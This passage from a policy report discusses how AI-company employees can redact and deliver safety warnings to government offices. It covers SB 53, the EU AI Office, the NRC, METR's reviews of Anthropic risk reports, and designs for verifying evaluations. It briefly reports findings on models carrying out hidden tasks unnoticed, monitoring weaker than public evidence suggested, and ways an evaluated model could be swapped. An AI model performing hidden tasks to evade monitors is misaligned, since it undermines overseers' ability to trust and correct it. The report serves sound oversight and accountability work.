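Readers can't verify that sentence, but a member of Congress could ask the company whether it is true. California law would not protect an employee who gave it to a journalist, so the employee would normally prepare it for officials to release.

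At first, the employee leaves the training change out of even the annex. They could add it in a second sealed note if the company's reply made it relevant.

### Who should do the redacting

Four parties might redact a warning, and each has reasons to remove too much or too little.

| Who redacts | What they know best | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee** | Which facts prove the claim | Keeps sensitive details because they are convincing |
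| **Employee's lawyer** | Which disclosures the law protects | Cuts anything that creates legal risk, however useful |
| **Receiving office** | What an investigation needs | Withholds too much, because officials take more blame for leaks than for secrecy |
| **Company** | What its rivals don't know | Removes what embarrasses it |

Employees also take a personal risk when they redact a warning on their own. Mikita Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing materials with outsiders, but OpenAI still dismissed him. An employee can underestimate how much a passage would reveal to a rival, and the company can later exaggerate how much it revealed.

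It therefore makes sense to divide the work. The employee and a lawyer prepare the version for officials, who have to keep it confidential, so a mistake there does the least harm. The receiving office decides what the public sees. The company knows most about its own secrets, so it may propose removals and give reasons, but it shouldn't make the final decision. The office should secure the original records before asking the company for proposals, because the request will reveal that somebody has complained.

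### What SB 53 lets a company remove

California has written some of these ideas into law for companies' own safety documents. Under SB 53, a developer may redact public disclosures only as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with law, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* omits public safety and legal compliance from its list for the safety frameworks that large developers publish, but the statute includes both.

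The statute also requires the developer to keep the unredacted material for five years, justify each redaction, and describe its character as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. A company could therefore write "one evaluation result removed for public safety" without naming the test.

A company may not redact information just because it is embarrassing. But "trade secret" is a broad term, and the company is the first to decide what it covers. The law firm ZwillGen warns companies against redacting so much that they undercut the disclosure.

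Because the law requires the company to keep the originals, an investigator can demand them, and an employee has less reason to copy them.

These rules would not necessarily have exposed the omission in the invented case. The company left the result out without marking or explaining the omission, so a reader would not know that anything was missing. The rules on redaction also apply to published documents, while the company sent its report to the government. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. The permission to redact published documents does not obviously give a company the right to leave a result out of such a summary. A materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk can bring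 a penalty of up to $1 million.

### What METR found behind Anthropic's redactions

Outsiders can rarely compare a redacted safety report with the original. METR has done so several times with Anthropic's risk reports, and the missing material has mattered more in the later reviews.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked the evaluator to comment publicly on its planned redactions. METR used four tests:

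- the scope of the redactions;
- whether the stated reasons were right;
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how those models differ, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred. METR found them justified on balance, and only two affected its assessment: an estimate of how much more computing went into Claude Opus 4, and details of how that model differed from its successor. At METR's suggestion, the public report disclosed that METR had received this information but did not include it. METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Other reviewers could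 easily ask the same question.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as protecting public safety. One of the four contained no intellectual property, though METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR thought the fifth label should also have mentioned operational security, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

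Some of the most useful facts in that review were never in Anthropic's report, so no redaction showed that they were missing. Anthropic told METR privately that a scan of its training environments for bad incentives had failed on 4 percent of them, though a basic manual check suggested that the unscanned ones were no more worrying than the rest. It also disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed. The flaws probably made the model look more capable than it was, but they also made METR slightly more inclined to suspect undetected problems in other experiments. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included each of these facts in the report. A reviewer who checks only the redactions would miss an omission like the one in the invented case.

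Anthropic's control over publication hasn't kept METR from criticising the company. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, states at the start that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement does a company almost no harm and lets readers know whether to worry about the gaps.

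The missing material did change a judgement in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic argued, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing from it.

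Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Jurkovic and colleagues could correct that without publishing the examples, by reporting whether they made the monitoring look better or worse. An employee can do the same in a redacted warning, for instance by writing that the withheld records make the company's safeguards look worse.

Two weeks later, the redactions were far larger. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic said the confidential material could help other AI developers move faster. That can be a safety reason as well as a commercial one, and the explanation doesn't show which mattered more. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions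 about risk, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading.

Small changes of wording can mislead too. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". "Roughly two" would also have revealed less than the exact figure. Anyone who replaces an exact figure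 with a more general one should still convey its uncertainty, especially near a threshold. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends giving evaluators deep access and having them share evidence and conclusions, because the company can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

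Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Her objection is strong when experts disagree about what the evidence means, as they might about the speed of research. It applies much less to the omitted biological result, because an official who sees the three records can confirm with little judgement that one lacks a number.

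### How redaction fails

The simplest mistake is to remove so much that nobody can check the claim. "An AI company withheld an important safety result" reveals no secrets, but an official who read it wouldn't know which record to request. A warning to officials needs to identify at least the company, the record and an approximate date. If those details are too sensitive to send through the available channel, the employee needs to use a safer one instead of leaving them out.

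A text can also be safe alone but dangerous in combination with others. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in hospital data without names by matching dates of birth, sexes and postcodes against a voter list she had bought for $20. In the invented case, suppose the company's published policy names ten biological tests and its report gives reassuring results for nine. If the report becomes public, anyone who reads a warning that one result is missing can identify the test by comparing the report with the policy. The second reader should therefore check the warning against its earlier versions and what the company has published. Giving everyone outside government the same text also helps, because recipients can't learn more by comparing copies.

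A redacted file can still reveal what the author removed. In 2019 lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with black bars over text that reporters could still copy. Deleting the text isn't always enough, because tiny shifts in the position of the remaining letters can reveal a deleted name. The researchers Maxwell Bland, Anushya Iyer and Kirill Levchenko showed this in 2022 and recovered hundreds of real redactions this way. A newly typed summary avoids both problems.

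Other traces identify the author. In 2017 *The Intercept* sent the US government a copy of a secret report on Russian hacking to check that it was authentic. According to the FBI, creases in the copy suggested that somebody had printed it. Six people had printed the report, and one of them, Reality Winner, had also emailed the news site from her work computer. A court later sentenced her to more than five years in prison. The published pages also carried faint yellow dots that recorded the printer's serial number and the time of printing.

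The facts in a text can identify its author even if the text is newly typed. In the invented case, 40 people can open the test results, but perhaps only five have also read the final report, and only two know the day the passage disappeared. The public version already narrows the list to five, because its author must know both the result and the report. Adding the date would narrow it to two. The attorney general needs that date to find the right draft, but the public doesn't.

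Finally, a secrecy label can hide embarrassment. After a B-29 bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the plane had been testing secret equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. A victim's daughter obtained the declassified report about half a century later. It described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. A federal appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005 because the Air Force could honestly have believed that details about the aircraft were sensitive.

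The case shows why the stated reason for a redaction deserves little trust unless somebody independent reads the original. An official hiding negligence can give the same reason as an honest one. METR's comparisons provide this check for Anthropic's reports, although Anthropic chose to allow them.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a substitute for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely passed between people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died.

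The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked but could not order the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that could let someone repeat the experiments. The board wanted those details shared privately with scientists and health officials who had a good reason to see them, such as looking for the same mutations in wild viruses. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, made his journal's cooperation depend on a government plan for sharing them.

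The government never set up such a system. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, who would hold the papers and how to keep recipients from passing them on. A federal agency that held the details might also have had to release them under the US Freedom of Information Act. US export controls exempt published research, but sending unpublished details to selected foreign scientists could have required licences. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would do more good than quickly publishing partial ones.

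Both teams revised their papers, and Fouchier's new version made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. In March the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The board cited new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials monitor the virus. One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce that outcome. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

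The redaction failed partly because there was no system for restricted sharing, which left the board to choose between publishing everything and withholding details from the people who could use them. The board also reversed its advice because its view of the risks and benefits had changed. The employee's warning is easier to redact than the flu papers because the public can understand that a result is missing without learning any biology. The sealed annex still needs an office that can store it securely and control who reads it.

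## Government offices that can receive secret warnings

Some AI employees don't know that any government office can receive their warnings. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes one who knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement. Another thought an anonymous leak to journalists might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a structured channel. A few survey answers can't show how common these views are, but they suggest that without a known office, some employees will take their warnings to the press, where nobody controls what happens to a secret.

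### What a receiving office has to do

Suppose the employee in the invented case wants to report the omitted biological result. A good office would handle the report in eight steps:

1. **Accept a first contact without a name.** The employee opens an anonymous inbox and sends the one-sentence warning. The office has to be able to write back, because it will have questions.
2. **Check that the sender is an insider.** The government already has the company's report, so the employee can mention an unpublished detail that an official can look up. That proves access to the report but not to the test result. A lawyer who knows the employee's name could vouch for the rest.
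3. **Sort by urgency.** The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, offers a possible scale. It gives companies 24 hours to disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days to report other critical incidents. The omitted result would become urgent if the company were about to release the model.
4. **Arrange a secure transfer.** An encrypted web form is good enough for a score and a date. A description of a secret training method should go by hand to a named official.
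5. **Store the material safely.** The office keeps it on machines with no connection to its ordinary network, logs every reader and deletes what the case no longer needs.
6. **Limit onward sharing.** An official who wants a biologist's opinion can pass on the score and the threshold without the employee's name or job.
7. **Act by a deadline.** The office demands the company's records, refers the case to another authority or closes it.
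8. **Reply to the sender.** The reply can be as short as "we have obtained the records". Ganz and Koch call the belief that nothing will happen the main deterrent to whistleblowing.

An office can also combine warnings that mean little separately. If compartmentalisation kept everyone from seeing the omission, an employee who knew the score and another who had read the report might each send the office a vague worry, and an official could connect them. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar problem at Boeing, where employees who had each seen safety hazards couldn't show the whole pattern because they didn't know about one another.

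### Five offices compared

| Office | Legal basis | Security | Technical staff | Duty to act or reply | Published figures on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Office** | AI Act; EU Whistleblower Directive | Anonymous encrypted inbox with few readers | More than 40 in its safety unit | Replies by set deadlines | None known |
| **California attorney general** | SB 53; state hotline law | Confidential hotline | Not known | Refers hotline calls; no deadline | Annual reports from 2027 |
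| **California Office of Emergency Services** | SB 53 | Confidential web portal | Not known | Must review companies' incident reports, may review the public's | Annual reports from 2027 |
| **Congressional committees** | Congress's power to investigate | Secure rooms for some committees | Few | None | None known |
| **Center for AI Standards and Innovation** | None specific to employees' reports | No known channel | Specialists who test models | None | None known |

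### The EU AI Office

The AI Office's whistleblower tool comes closest to covering all eight steps. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can report anonymously, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) notes that the office also welcomes information about activities that endanger health or public trust. An employee can therefore report such a danger without identifying a breach of the AI Act, although the legal protection is narrower.

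AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the sender's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI isn't a neutral source, because it advised the Commission on the channel's policies, but it concedes it cannot verify the protections in practice.

The office has promised to reply about as quickly as the EU Whistleblower Directive requires, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). It also aims to tell senders within 14 working days whether it has the authority to handle the case, and in exceptional cases it may take six months to give feedback. The office can meet all of these deadlines without having fixed the problem.

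An employee who uses the wrong EU AI Office complaint channel could be exposed. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the two channels other than the whistleblower tool require a name. In one of these, which is for businesses that build products on another company's model, the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a file, and the accused company can see the file.

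The office can follow up on a credible report. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to demand documents, request access to models, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Stan puts the responsible unit at 36 people, while a Commission vice-president told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Either number is small for supervising the world's leading AI companies, but probably large enough to assess a few serious warnings.

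The three people who read the reports can't be experts in biology, hacking and model training at once, so they will have to consult that unit. The channel's secrecy depends on how much of the reports they share with it.

### California's two offices

The employee in the invented case would normally go to California's attorney general. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* found it unclear whether SB 53 means the state or the federal attorney general. The rest of the law suggests the state office, because it lets covered employees use an existing state hotline and requires the Attorney General to report to California's Legislature. Tech Policy Press also doubted whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", and the law doesn't settle that.

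The hotline law requires the attorney general to refer calls to the appropriate authority and to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, but it doesn't require an investigation. SB 53 adds no deadline for the state to act and no duty to reply. It does require large AI companies to run an anonymous internal channel and update the sender every month, so an employee could hear more from the company that hid the result than from the state.

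The Office of Emergency Services has the more modern intake system. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where companies and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. But SB 53 defines these as events such as a death after a theft of weights, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition doesn't cover a model passing a biological test. SB 53's ban on retaliation also doesn't list this office as a recipient of reports, so an employee who used the portal might have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law for protection.

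The office could still supply important evidence. The invented company sends the office a summary of internal risks, which only staff with a specific need to know may read. If the company also left the result out of that summary, an investigator from the attorney general's office could compare the summary with the employee's account.

SB 53 lets either office pass incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but it doesn't need the sender's consent or a written reason. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. The exemption doesn't mention reports from employees outside SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee, so those reports would depend on the general exemptions for investigations.

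Both offices must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027. If the attorney general has received only one report, a company may be able to infer from the total alone that somebody has complained. Grouping several years together would be safer while there are few reports.

Little is known about either office's technical skills. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats how California will triage incident information as undecided. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which is a good sign, but one hire doesn't show that the office has a technical team.

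California may soon have more power to act on what it learns. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting and for authority to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. This authority would make a fast, well-informed receiving office more valuable, because a false or misunderstood warning could lead to a very damaging order.

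### Congress and the federal testing centre

Congressional committees can pursue a warning by subpoenaing records and questioning executives under oath. Individual members can only request information, so the twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI about its dismissed safety researchers could not compel an answer.

The intelligence committees have secure rooms and staff with clearances, but a member's personal office is an ordinary office. The House has a Whistleblower Ombuds, which trains congressional offices to handle whistleblowers' reports. No rule requires a committee to investigate a private employee's warning or tell the sender what happened to it.

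Members of Congress are also hard to bind to secrecy, because the Constitution protects them from prosecution or lawsuits for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read part of the Pentagon Papers into the record of a subcommittee. Congress is therefore useful to warn when the executive branch is hiding something, but sending it the details of a training method is risky. A member needs only the short version of the warning to start asking questions.

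The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with companies. It has no publicly known channel for employees' reports. An employee who contacted it would probably be reporting to a "federal authority" under SB 53, and could use the federal trade secret immunity if the report concerned a suspected violation of law. But CAISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation for much of its access, so an official there might hesitate to confront a company that could stop cooperating.

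CAISI would be more useful as an adviser. SB 53 already allows the attorney general to send reports to the federal government, so California could ask CAISI's specialists whether a score of 62 is alarming when the threshold is 50, without identifying the employee.

### A designated hotline or office

Before California passed SB 53, Bullock and Arnold (2025), of the Institute for Law and AI, commented on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They recommended a secure, government-run hotline or office for AI disclosures, with procedures for "receiving, processing, sharing, and acting upon" them. They thought this might matter even more than protection from retaliation.

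Bullock and Arnold argued that companies would face less risk of their secrets reaching competitors, and that employees would have better reason to expect a risky disclosure to achieve something. The government would also be ready for dangers nobody can yet specify. They expected that without such preparation, there would be no clear chain of command, and officials might ignore important information or fail to pass it to decision-makers.

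California has partly adopted this idea, with a hotline and a portal for receiving warnings, but it has no public procedure for handling a warning from the first call to a decision. The proposal doesn't specify who should run the office, how secure it should be or how quickly it must act. Two older American systems show what can go wrong when those details are missing or badly chosen.

### Classified complaints and the dispute of 2019

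The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies bring classified complaints to Congress through an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside the government. The complaint has to raise an "urgent concern". In 2019 that meant a serious or flagrant abuse, violation or deficiency in an intelligence activity involving classified information, a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or a reprisal for reporting, but not a disagreement about public policy.

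The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the agency head, who has 7 days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. If it does not, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow the agency head's directions on how to do so securely. Everyone who receives the complaint this way can lawfully handle secrets.

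The system broke down over a complaint dated August 12, 2019, about President Trump's request that Ukraine's president investigate Joe Biden. The whistleblower put the main account in an unclassified letter and the most sensitive details in a classified appendix. Inspector General Michael Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent, and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, on August 26.

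Maguire didn't forward the complaint. The Justice Department advised him that a president's diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, so the complaint didn't meet the definition and he had no duty to send it. Atkinson disagreed, partly because the director's responsibilities cover foreign interference in elections. Nearly 70 inspectors general later objected that the department's opinion could deter whistleblowers.

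The department had a serious textual argument, since the law limited urgent concerns to activities within the director's responsibility. But the department's reading let the executive branch overrule the official legally responsible for judging a complaint about the head of that branch.

Atkinson told the committees on September 9 that the complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The committees received the complaint on September 25, 44 days after it was dated, although the statutory steps should have taken at most 21. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

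The complaint's author had also raised the matter through a CIA lawyer before filing. The *New York Times* reported that the White House then learned of it. Secure storage can't prevent this kind of leak, because people learned of the complaint through official contacts.

Most AI employees can't use this route because they don't work on intelligence activities, but its design offers lessons for a new office. Fixed deadlines helped the committees see that something was wrong, but the deadlines couldn't ensure forwarding because the agency head controlled it. In the invented case, officials might have known about the omitted result and accepted it. A receiving office that answered to those officials would have the same weakness.

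### How the nuclear regulator handles allegations

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants, and most people who report concerns to it work for private companies. It calls their reports allegations, meaning unproven claims of wrongdoing or inadequacy. Workers can call a hotline or speak to the inspectors stationed at each operating plant, and the company must post a notice explaining how. A similar notice would have helped the AI employee who had never heard of a government channel.

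Each allegation gets a case number. The commission's procedures normally call for an acknowledgement letter within 30 days. Within the same period, a review board assesses how serious the allegation is and decides whether to inspect the plant, open an investigation or ask the company for information. The commission updates the sender about every 180 days while the case is open, then explains its findings in a closing letter. The programme handled several hundred allegations a year in the 2010s, which gave its staff regular practice and allowed the public to follow trends.

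Asking the company for information is easy, but the procedures advise against it if the request would reveal who sent it, or if the managers who would answer it are the subject of the complaint. Both reasons would apply in the invented case, since few people could have noticed the omission and the managers answering the request may be responsible for it.

The commission doesn't promise absolute confidentiality. It may have to identify a sender, for example to deal with an overriding safety problem or to investigate retaliation against that person. It explains these limits to people who report, which is fairer than making an unconditional promise it might have to break.

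The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedures weren't enough to make it act. In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, complained that the plant was moving its entire core of hot fuel into a cooling pool in breach of its licence. Commission staff had known about the practice for years. After *Time* put Galatis on its cover in 1996, the commission's head, Shirley Jackson, acknowledged that the agency had failed, and the reactor never restarted.

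An AI office would at first lack two of the NRC's main advantages. The commission can compare an allegation with detailed licence conditions, and its inspectors already know the plants. An official who received a warning about an AI model might have no binding standard to apply and nobody on site. The office would need its own experts even for a small number of cases.

### Governments leak too

A company could reasonably object that telling the government a secret creates another place to steal it from. American agencies have lost control of sensitive data many times:

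- In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records covering 21.5 million people.
- In 2016 hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took companies' unpublished results. The commission later alleged that traders had made at least $4.1 million from them.
- In 2022 California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, accidentally exposed personal data on about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed weapons.
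- In 2024 intruders reached a federal system holding chemical plants' security plans. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency found no evidence that they had taken data, but warned that they might have seen it.

The California case involved the office that now receives SB 53 reports, and the chemical case shows that even an agency responsible for cybersecurity can fail to protect hazardous information. Sending a secret training method to either kind of system would be unwise.

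Supporters of a receiving office can reply that these systems held large amounts of data or had many users, and that a small store with few readers limits the loss. Suppose an office receives 40 sealed annexes a year. Suppose also that each reader has a 0.5 percent chance a year of letting in a thief, for instance by losing a password, and that the thief would take everything.

| | Large store | Small store |
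|---|---|---|
| Readers | 200 | 5 |
| How long the office keeps an annex | 10 years | 6 months |
| Annexes held at once | 400 | 20 |
| Chance of a break-in each year | 63% | 2.5% |
| Expected annexes lost each year | about 250 | 0.5 |

The invented numbers exaggerate the benefit somewhat. A foreign intelligence service would try harder to reach five people with AI secrets than 200 with routine complaints, and investigations may take longer than six months. Five readers may also know too little to judge the warnings. But the small store could be many times easier to attack than assumed here and still lose far less.

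Federal courts adopted a similar approach in January 2021, after the SolarWinds hacking campaign appeared to have compromised their electronic filing system. They began accepting highly sensitive documents only on paper or on a secure device, and storing them on computers with no network connection. An AI office could do the same for annexes and reserve its online inbox for first contacts.

The risk also depends on what the warning contains. An annex that gives the location of the test record and the names of people who can confirm the account would help a thief much less than the record itself. If 40 people at the company can already open the test result, giving three careful officials access adds little to the risk of a leak. The objection is much stronger for algorithmic secrets, especially if the office is less secure than the company.

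### Lawyers and other intermediaries

An employee who doesn't trust a government office, or doesn't know which one to choose, can start with an intermediary, such as a lawyer. The lawyer can contact the office without naming the client, confirm that the client works at the company, and deliver the annex by hand. Communications with a lawyer for legal advice are generally privileged, so a company usually can't demand them in a lawsuit.

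In November 2020 hackers broke into Covington & Burling, a large Washington law firm, and reached information about some of its clients. Because lawyers' computers can be hacked, a lawyer shouldn't keep a description of a dangerous capability longer than necessary. Few lawyers know much about AI. AIWI runs a list of lawyers who take whistleblowers' cases, many of them for free, and offers grants for whistleblowers' legal defence.

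Psst.org, a nonprofit that supports technology workers, offers an encrypted "digital safe" where people can leave information about a concern. It also looks for others with related concerns, so that nobody has to come forward alone. This could connect two employees who each know half of what was left out. But the safe would become a valuable target if it filled with AI secrets, and Psst.org has no power to demand a company's records.

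AIWI's Third Opinion service helps employees who aren't yet sure they have anything to report. According to Ganz and Koch, it lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously through a secure platform without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together.

The employee in the invented case could ask whether a risk report that covers biological tests should mention a model that passed one. The question contains no secret, and a clear answer would help the employee decide whether to contact the attorney general. It may be impossible to ask about a dangerous training method without revealing it, so that question is better left to an official, or to an evaluator whom the company has already authorised to know about the method.

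## Checking a warning without copying the evidence

After the attorney general's office receives the employee's warning, an official has to find out whether it is true. That usually means answering a narrow question, such as whether a certain record contains a certain score. The official can often get the answer while the record stays where it is, so the office has no copy of the record to leak.

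### Four designs

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Whom everyone has to trust | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading room at the company** | Inspectors without devices | Notes and a finding | The inspectors; the company, to provide the right records | Mostly staff time | The company leaves records out |
| **Regulator's isolated facility** | A copy of the model or records | A finding | Everyone who runs the facility | Highest: building, guards, AI chips | Someone steals the copy; officials bend to political pressure |
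| **Remote interface** | Test questions | Answers or scores | The company, to connect the right model | Lowest | The company connects another model or leaves filters on |
| **Hardware that protects encrypted data** | Encrypted model, encrypted questions | One score | The chip maker; whoever can touch the machine | Low per test, after costly development | Someone attacks the chip; the test measures the wrong thing |

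American courts use something like a reading room to protect software secrets. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model order for patent cases, under which the other side's experts read a company's source code on a computer with no internet access in a secured room. They may ask for paper copies of limited parts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests similar measures for outsiders who check whether an AI company follows its own safety policy, including review rooms, escorts, a check-in for devices and a log of every file the reviewer reads. The main burden on the company is time, since managers negotiate the terms, lawyers oversee the documents and staff sit for interviews.

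The log of files the inspector opens can expose the employee who wrote the warning. If the inspector opens only the September result and two drafts of the report, managers can work out what the warning was about and who could have written it. The inspector should therefore also open many files that aren't needed for the case, or the office should keep the log itself until the case is over.

The company can deliver an encrypted copy of the model to a regulator's facility, where officials run it on machines with no outside connection. The company can't see what they ask, which is useful if the questions are secret. But the chips needed to run a 2-terabyte model probably cost several hundred thousand dollars, not including the building. The Federation of American Scientists considers the cost of government evaluation manageable, because some federally funded research centres already have secure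 facilities and technical staff under Defense Department contracts.

Keeping the facility independent may be harder than securing the building. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally reporting to a White House office. A test would settle little if the people running it reported to officials who had accepted the omission.

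Remote testing needs the fewest resources of any design. The evaluator sends questions to the model over a connection, and the weights stay where they are. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models this way in the summer of 2025, with some safeguards relaxed, which shows that even rivals can accept it. For a biological test, the interface can score the answers on the company's side and return only the total, so that no hazardous text leaves the company. However, the evaluator can't tell which model is answering. The company could connect a weaker version, by mistake or on purpose, and the evaluator would score the wrong model without knowing it.

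### Running a test that neither side can see

Special hardware can remove part of that doubt. The technique, called confidential computing, uses chips with a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test would run as follows:

1. The company and the evaluator agree on a test program, and both inspect its code.
2. The chip loads the program and issues a signed statement that identifies exactly which program it loaded.
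3. Both sides check the statement. The company then releases the key to its encrypted weights, and the evaluator releases the key to its encrypted questions, to that program only.
4. The program decrypts both inside the protected area, runs the test, outputs the score and erases everything else.

The evaluator tests the model without seeing its weights, and the company can't train a model to pass because it never sees the questions. The chip works on decrypted data in a place nobody can look into. Existing methods for computing directly on encrypted data are far too slow for the largest models.

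A test score reveals very little about a model's weights. A score on a 1,000-question test has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits of information, while a 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. Even an evaluator who repeated the test every day for a century would learn almost nothing about the weights.

Trials so far have been small. In *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a working prototype and ran standard safety tests on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights are already public. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried a similar arrangement with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using an old public model as a stand-in. These trials show that the procedure works, but not that a company would trust it with its best model.

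In October 2025 American researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected systems built on Intel and AMD processors. The attack also undermined the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. It requires physical access, which the company would have if it kept the machine. In that case an evaluator could not rely on the signed statement alone, and the two sides would have to lock the machine in a cabinet that neither could open without the other.

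Even perfect hardware could confirm only half of the employee's warning, that the model passes the biological test. Somebody would still have to read the report to see that it leaves out the result.

### Proving that a record existed

The employee's warning also depends on what the company's records contained in September and October, and the company has weeks to change them before an inspector arrives. A cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file, can reveal such changes. A common method turns a file of any length, even a whole model, into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but moving one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

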